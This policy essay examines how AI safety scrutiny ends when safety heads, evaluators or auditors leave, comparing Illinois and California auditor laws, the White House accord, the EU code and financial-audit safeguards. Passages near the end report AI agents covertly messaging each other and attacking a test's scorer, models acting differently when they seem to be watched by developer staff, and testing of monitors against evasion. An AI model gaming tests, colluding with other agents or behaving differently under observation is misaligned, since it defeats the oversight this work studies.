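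Item 304 offers a better model than a general demand for reasons. A similar rule could require a developer to state whether its departing head of safety had objected in writing to a release or a change in the safety framework during the past two years, and whether managers had overruled the objection. The developer would have to answer even if the person left for an unrelated reason, such as to look after a sick parent. A yes-or-no answer would be harder for a lawyer to soften, and the former head of safety could say whether it was accurate. The main risk is that managers would discourage people from putting objections in writing. A framework that required a written recommendation before each release would make that harder.

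Companies can fairly object that publishing all this might make an ordinary resignation look like a protest, or reveal something about an unreleased model. Sending the details to a regulator and publishing only the fact of the exit would address most of these concerns. British banks already do roughly this. They must generally tell the Financial Conduct Authority within seven business days when an approved senior manager leaves, and give more detail if they dismissed the manager or the manager resigned while under investigation.

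The rule should also require a notice whenever the person in charge of the tests in a developer's safety framework, whatever their job title, stops overseeing them, even if that person stays at the company. A duty to report only resignations would not have covered Scandinaro, who stayed at OpenAI in a narrower role.

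## What happens when an outside safety auditor leaves or is dropped?

A company listed in the United States must report the departure of its financial auditor within four business days, but an AI developer has no such deadline when it parts with its safety auditor. Illinois and California both passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, but neither state requires the developer or the auditor to announce that they have stopped working together. Outsiders may learn of the split only if one side talks about it or an expected report never appears.

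### How outside scrutiny ends

Most evaluators have no legal right of access to a developer. They work under contracts, some of which last only weeks, so a company that dislikes their findings can usually let the contract end instead of dismissing them.

| How scrutiny ends or shrinks | Who decides | What the public would probably learn |
|---|---|---|
| The contract expires without a renewal | Usually the developer | Nothing, unless one side had announced further work |
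| The evaluator gets less access than before | The developer | Whatever the evaluator may write about the limits of its work |
| Findings disappear behind redactions | The developer | That something is missing, if the evaluator may mention it |
| The evaluator withdraws | The evaluator | Its reasons, as far as its confidentiality agreement allows |
| The evaluator's staff join the developer | The people who move | The new job, but seldom how it affected the evaluation |

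Narrower access is probably the hardest of these to notice, because the evaluator stays and still publishes its report. Suppose an evaluator reads every incident report one year and only a sample the next, and finds no serious problem either time. The second finding is much weaker evidence of safety, but a reader who sees only the conclusions will think nothing has changed. In October 2026, METR proposed a partial remedy, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, let assessments be published promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

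An evaluator that leaves loses its access and may still be bound by confidentiality, while the developer can look for a less demanding replacement. Threatening to leave may therefore give an evaluator more influence than leaving. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish. Days later Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings, and a person familiar with the talks said the company had become more open during them. METR's ability to refuse bad terms may have helped, since a developer gains little credibility from an unknown evaluator. But Anthropic had also publicly promised embedded evaluators a month earlier, and failing to announce any would have been embarrassing.

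### The rules in Illinois and California

Illinois is the only state that requires large AI developers to hire an independent safety auditor, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Its law, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so no auditor can have resigned from one yet.

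The table compares the signed text of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, with two California laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), and SB 813 lets the state designate some of them as "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

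| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must anyone have an audit? | Yes, large frontier developers, every year | No | No |
| Main date | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, if later | Auditors must register from 1 January 2029 | The state must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028 |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The developer | Left open, but the audited company may pay | Left open, but the assessed company may pay |
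| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and pay may not depend on results | No relationship likely to impair independence, and no auditing of one's own work | The state must consider conflicts of interest, and pay may not depend on results |
| Auditors who join the developer | No rule | No job talks with the company while working on its audit | No specific rule |
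| Developer's staff who join the auditor | No rule | No work for 12 months on an audit of matters they were responsible for | No specific rule |
| Protection for the auditor's staff | None in the Act | Yes, if they report the auditor's own breaches | None in the Act |
| Duty to report a change of auditor | None | None | None |

Under the Illinois law, the auditor must get all the material it reasonably needs, including full versions of documents the developer has published with redactions. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and may forbid copies or notes. In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material departures from the rules, list the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest.

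In the report, the auditor must also assess how the developer has chosen and "empowered" the senior people responsible for applying its safety rules. This is probably the law's most useful provision for anyone worried about departures. If a head of safety left in March and the post was still empty in November, the auditor would have to consider whether anybody had the authority to run the required tests. An auditor could also examine the effect of a reorganisation such as OpenAI's in July 2026, which outsiders have had to judge largely from a leaked memo and an organisation chart.

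The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It makes the redactions itself and must describe what it removed and why. It isn't clear whether state officials can see the redacted material. One clause gives the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency access to the report "with redactions", but another exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests. Legislators evidently expected officials to hold some complete reports but did not clearly give officials a right to demand them.

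### An auditor who quits in August

Suppose a developer hires an auditor in February 2028. By August the auditor has concluded that the developer skipped a test its safety framework required. The developer reads the framework differently, and the auditor resigns before finishing the audit. The developer does not have to publish anything, because the 30-day deadline for publication starts only when it receives a report. It hires another firm, which accepts the developer's reading and reports in December that the developer has substantially complied.

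The public would see a favourable report and might not know that another auditor had been involved. SB 315 does not require the new auditor to speak to the old one, or the developer to mention the dispute. The old auditor may have signed a confidentiality agreement, which the Act allows the developer to demand. The Act's whistleblower section does not cover the old auditor's employees, because it protects only a developer's own safety staff. They could probably still tell the attorney general in confidence. A developer that breaks its own framework also breaks the Act, and the federal trade-secret immunity covers anyone who reports a suspected violation to an official. Talking to a newspaper would be as risky for them as for a former employee of the developer.

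If the developer didn't replace the auditor, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to $1 million for the missing audit, and up to $3 million for later violations. Every developer covered has revenue of over $500 million, so even the smallest might prefer the fine to a damaging report.

A developer can also choose a different auditor for the next year after an audit is over. SB 315 bans payment by results, but the prospect of renewal can have much the same effect. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer, and a harsh report would cut its chance of keeping the work next year from 90% to 40%. An honest but harsh report would cost the auditor an expected $1 million, even though its pay for the current audit did not depend on the findings. A longer contract that the developer could not easily end would reduce this pressure.

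### What California left voluntary

No Californian law requires independent audits of AI developers for catastrophic risks. SB 813 expressly does not require developers to submit to audits, and AB 1405 regulates auditors without requiring anyone to hire one, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that audits are now mandatory. A separate law, described in Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, does require independent child-safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots.

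AB 1405 also defines an audit fairly narrowly, as an assessment of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A registered auditor might, for example, check whether a developer followed its SB 53 framework. A research group that tests a model for dangerous capabilities, without checking compliance with any law, would probably not have to register.

California restricts when auditors can take jobs with the companies they audit, while Illinois does not. An earlier draft of California's AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after an audit. The signed law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit. An auditor could therefore go easy on a developer and apply for a job there as soon as the work is finished, without breaking this rule. The longer ban would have discouraged that.

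The protection for auditors' staff has a similar gap. An employee who tells the attorney general that her firm hid a conflict of interest has a claim if the firm punishes her. If she reports that the audited model is dangerous, AB 1405 protects her only if her report also reveals a breach by the auditor. This is odd, because the state set up the register to help reveal problems at developers.

AB 1405 helps somewhat when an auditor's access shrinks, because the auditor must describe material gaps in the evidence or access it had and keep its records for ten years. But the report goes to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. The public register won't show a change of auditor either. An auditor must update its entry within 90 days of a material change, but the entry lists its qualifications and methods, not its clients.

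SB 813 adds a voluntary credential. A designated organisation must report each year on relevant changes in its funding and governance, and the state must have procedures for ending a designation because of conflicts of interest. An early version would have given developers of certified models a presumption in court that they had taken reasonable care (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Under the final text, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. This weaker protection gives developers less reason to seek an audit, but also less reason to look for the most lenient auditor.

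Newsom brought several deadlines forward by executive order nine days after signing the laws. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that the state must publish its criteria for designation by 1 May 2027. The article gives two dates for opening the register, 1 May 2027 and 1 December 2027. Newsom also asked in the order for advice by 16 November 2026 on whether to place auditors on site at the leading developers. A developer would find it much harder to drop an on-site auditor required by law than one it had invited.

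### The White House accord and the European code

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and President Trump described it as a way for companies to "self-police", according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. A signatory that dropped its auditor would face criticism, but no court could order it to hire another under the accord.

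If the auditor reported to a board committee, it could tell directors about a dispute before it leaves. An auditor hired by the research executives whose work it examines has to complain to the people who can end its contract. Reporting to the board would probably matter more at Google or Meta than at OpenAI, which already has its Safety and Security Committee.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, drawn up by independent experts in 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter commits them to having qualified outsiders evaluate models that may pose systemic risks. A developer may skip the outside evaluation if its model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched properly and found nobody suitable. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search. The developer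 must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A developer that uses an exception must justify it in its report to the Commission's AI Office. A European regulator could therefore learn that an evaluator had left or been dropped when no American official would, although the public might not see the explanation. The exception for a failed search is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it could also tempt a developer to offer terms that no serious evaluator would accept. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

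### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced the most generous of the new arrangements on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees got company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which retells a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues. This partly answers Chiodo's objection that auditors need access to people more than to documents.

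METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic has good reason to guard its architecture, but assessing monitorability depends partly on knowing it. If Anthropic adopted a design in which the model did more of its reasoning out of sight, METR might notice that the readable reasoning had become less informative, but it could not examine the design to find out why.

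Anthropic may require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR may challenge them in public without revealing the redacted material. This is a good compromise, because a company that claims confidentiality to hide an embarrassing finding risks a public complaint from METR. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, is sceptical. She told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

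Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they may challenge. An evaluator moved to a lower tier would lose access but keep its contract, so it would help if Anthropic published each evaluator's tier and any change in it.

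Anthropic also expects evaluators to be independent, so they may not, for example, own its shares or take funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. This requirement suits METR, which is funded mainly by donations. It is less clear how it applies to Faculty, which is also due to evaluate Anthropic's models. Faculty belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, which set up a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to help large companies adopt Claude. The Illinois ban on a "financial interest in the other party" might not cover such a partnership. AB 1405 would be more likely to cover it, because it mentions business relationships that could impair independence.

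Anthropic compared METR's role with that of the inspectors that banking regulators station at the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that banks get teams of examiners with decades of established practice, and that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. His comment appears in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* among reactions from security vendors, who have their own services to sell, but his point about numbers is fair. More fundamentally, a bank cannot dismiss its inspectors, because they work for the regulator, which decides who comes and when they leave. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and Anthropic is not known to have promised an explanation if it withdraws that invitation.

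Working inside a developer may also affect an evaluator's test results. Transluce reported in August that frontier models behaved slightly differently depending on who the user appeared to be, and tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI developer. Newer models' written reasoning no longer showed that they had recognised the user. The effects were small on average, but an embedded evaluator who tests only through staff accounts could get a somewhat flattering picture of how a model treats the public.

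### What access produced at OpenAI

METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which used the agents' logs, is the best example so far of what outsiders can find when they have good access. METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on their message board. It also reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

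The outsiders also helped explain why the agents did it. METR thought the agents had mainly been trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, though the simplest explanation was that they were trying to steal the answers. The difference matters for prevention, because locking up the answers would not stop an agent from investigating the scorer. Without access to the logs, an evaluator would have had to guess or accept the developer's interpretation.

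But the investigation's one-week scope left out the message board's first appearance in May and the advice on 27 June to let the run continue. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's own report for these events, which are the best evidence of whether the company's staff could recognise a warning. A short scope can protect a company almost as well as a redaction, because an evaluator can have excellent access to one week and none to the decisions that led up to it.

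METR and Redwood's later attack on OpenAI's internal monitoring was more adversarial. This kind of test needs to be repeated after each major change, because a monitor that catches one generation of agents may miss the next. The original testers would know which attacks had nearly worked. OpenAI's November agreements keep outsiders working inside the company, but Apollo and Transluce will not be there for long. A series of short projects by different organisations could leave none of them with enough experience to notice a gradual decline.

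METR also lost its contact inside OpenAI when the company dismissed Korbak in October, and his successor may be more cautious about arguing for access.

### People who change sides

The same small group of people moves between developers, evaluators and government. Balesni went to OpenAI from Apollo, and Wang went there from the UK's AI Security Institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Christiano has worked in all three, and now has to recuse himself from some of his government work because of his seat at OpenAI.

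Staff moves between evaluators and developers have benefits. An evaluator who joins a developer knows what outsiders need to see, as Korbak and Balesni did. A developer's former employee who joins an evaluator knows which records exist and can tell when an answer is incomplete. But evaluators' staff may be lenient with a likely future employer, and when they leave, the evaluator loses people who know its methods. Developers usually pay much more, so evaluators are likely to lose more staff to developers than they gain.

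Suppose a registered auditor hired a researcher who had just left a developer, where she ran the tests for biological risks. She would know the tests' weak points better than anyone else, but under California's 12-month rule the auditor could not assign her to an audit of them for a year. By then the company might have released several new models. The rule is still sensible, because she would be judging her own work, and a person who left angrily might be as biased as one who left on good terms. The auditor could still use some of her knowledge by having her brief the team before the audit begins, if her confidentiality agreement and the state's rules allow it.

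Brundage's nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, develops standards for auditing frontier developers and argues for making audits normal. It does not plan to carry out audits itself, so it has no clients to lose by recommending strict rules. It does have some ties to the industry, since its donors include current and former employees of AI developers, but they gave as individuals, and a critic of one company might well want to support the institute. The more serious limitation is that Brundage can propose standards but cannot make developers accept them.

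Developers cannot drop government evaluators as they can private auditors, but government evaluators' staff are no more permanent. In *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, Collins (2026) reported on 21 July that Chris Fall had resigned as head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation after three months. Nobody gave a reason.

Fall left after three months as director, so he had little time to build relationships with developers or learn which of their claims to doubt, and he probably took less knowledge with him than a veteran tester would have. His departure is more likely to do damage through delay, because staff may put off difficult decisions until they know what the next director wants. The center also relies on developers' cooperation for access to unreleased models, and a company that dislikes a request can more easily wait if the person making it may soon leave.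 Federal ethics rules limit how former officials may lobby the government but generally do not stop them from joining a company their agency has tested.

### Lessons from financial auditing

Financial auditors face the same conflict, because the company they examine pays them. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000, and slightly more for consulting and other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress tightened the rules on who hires auditors, what else they may sell to a client and when they may go to work for that client. Several of these safeguards would suit AI safety audits, but others depend on a much larger profession.

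| Safeguard in American financial auditing | Would it work for AI safety audits now? |
|---|---|
| A committee of directors, not managers, hires and oversees the auditor | Yes |
| The company reports the auditor's exit, and the auditor can publicly disagree with its account | Yes, if secrets go to a regulator instead of the public |
| A new auditor asks the previous one about disputes with managers | Yes |
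| The auditor may not sell the client most kinds of consulting | Yes, but it would exclude some of the few candidates |
| An auditor cannot move straight into certain senior finance posts at the client without affecting the firm's independence | Partly |
| The partner in charge changes every five years | Partly |
| An official board inspects the audit firms | Not until there are standards to inspect against |

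The rule about asking the previous auditor would be especially valuable and would take almost no effort. In the Illinois example, the second firm would have contacted the first before taking the job and heard about the skipped test. The developer could refuse permission for that conversation, but a careful auditor would treat the refusal as a warning. Illinois could add the rule, and a duty to notify the attorney general of any change of auditor, without creating any new audit firms.

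Cooling-off periods are harder to transfer from accounting to AI. An accountant barred from joining one client can work for thousands of other companies, but a specialist in frontier AI safety has perhaps half a dozen developers to choose from and may audit several of them in a year. A 12-month ban after each audit could shut her out of most of the best-paid jobs in her field, and some good people would refuse to become auditors. A narrower ban, covering only the people who lead an audit and only jobs in the department they examined, would prevent the worst conflicts of interest while restricting auditors' careers less.

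Changing the whole audit firm at regular intervals, as European law generally requires for listed companies, would be even harder. Suppose five organisations can audit a frontier developer and two of them have conflicts of interest. If the current auditor has to leave, two candidates remain, and if the developer quarrels with one of those, only one is left. That firm could ask for better terms, but the developer could claim that no suitable auditor was available. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the team that built the model, and by that standard there may not be five qualified organisations today.

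The lack of standards is a problem even when there are enough auditors. SB 315 requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a term borrowed from accounting, but Krywko points out that nobody has settled what a rigorous audit of a frontier developer involves. When an accountant resigns over how a company recorded its revenue, other accountants can look up the rule. But if a safety auditor resigned because it wanted 500 attempts to break a model's safeguards and the developer allowed 50, outsiders would have no agreed number to judge either side by.

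Disputes about whether a developer kept its own promises are easier to judge. If its framework requires a test before release, an auditor can check whether the test was done, who approved the result and whether anyone objected. Illinois has therefore started with the part of the work that most resembles an ordinary audit. But if the framework's promises are vague, an auditor can certify only that the company met requirements that demand very little. SB 315 lets the auditor recommend improvements only to how the developer ensures compliance, so the auditor has no clear duty to tell the public that the promises themselves are too weak.
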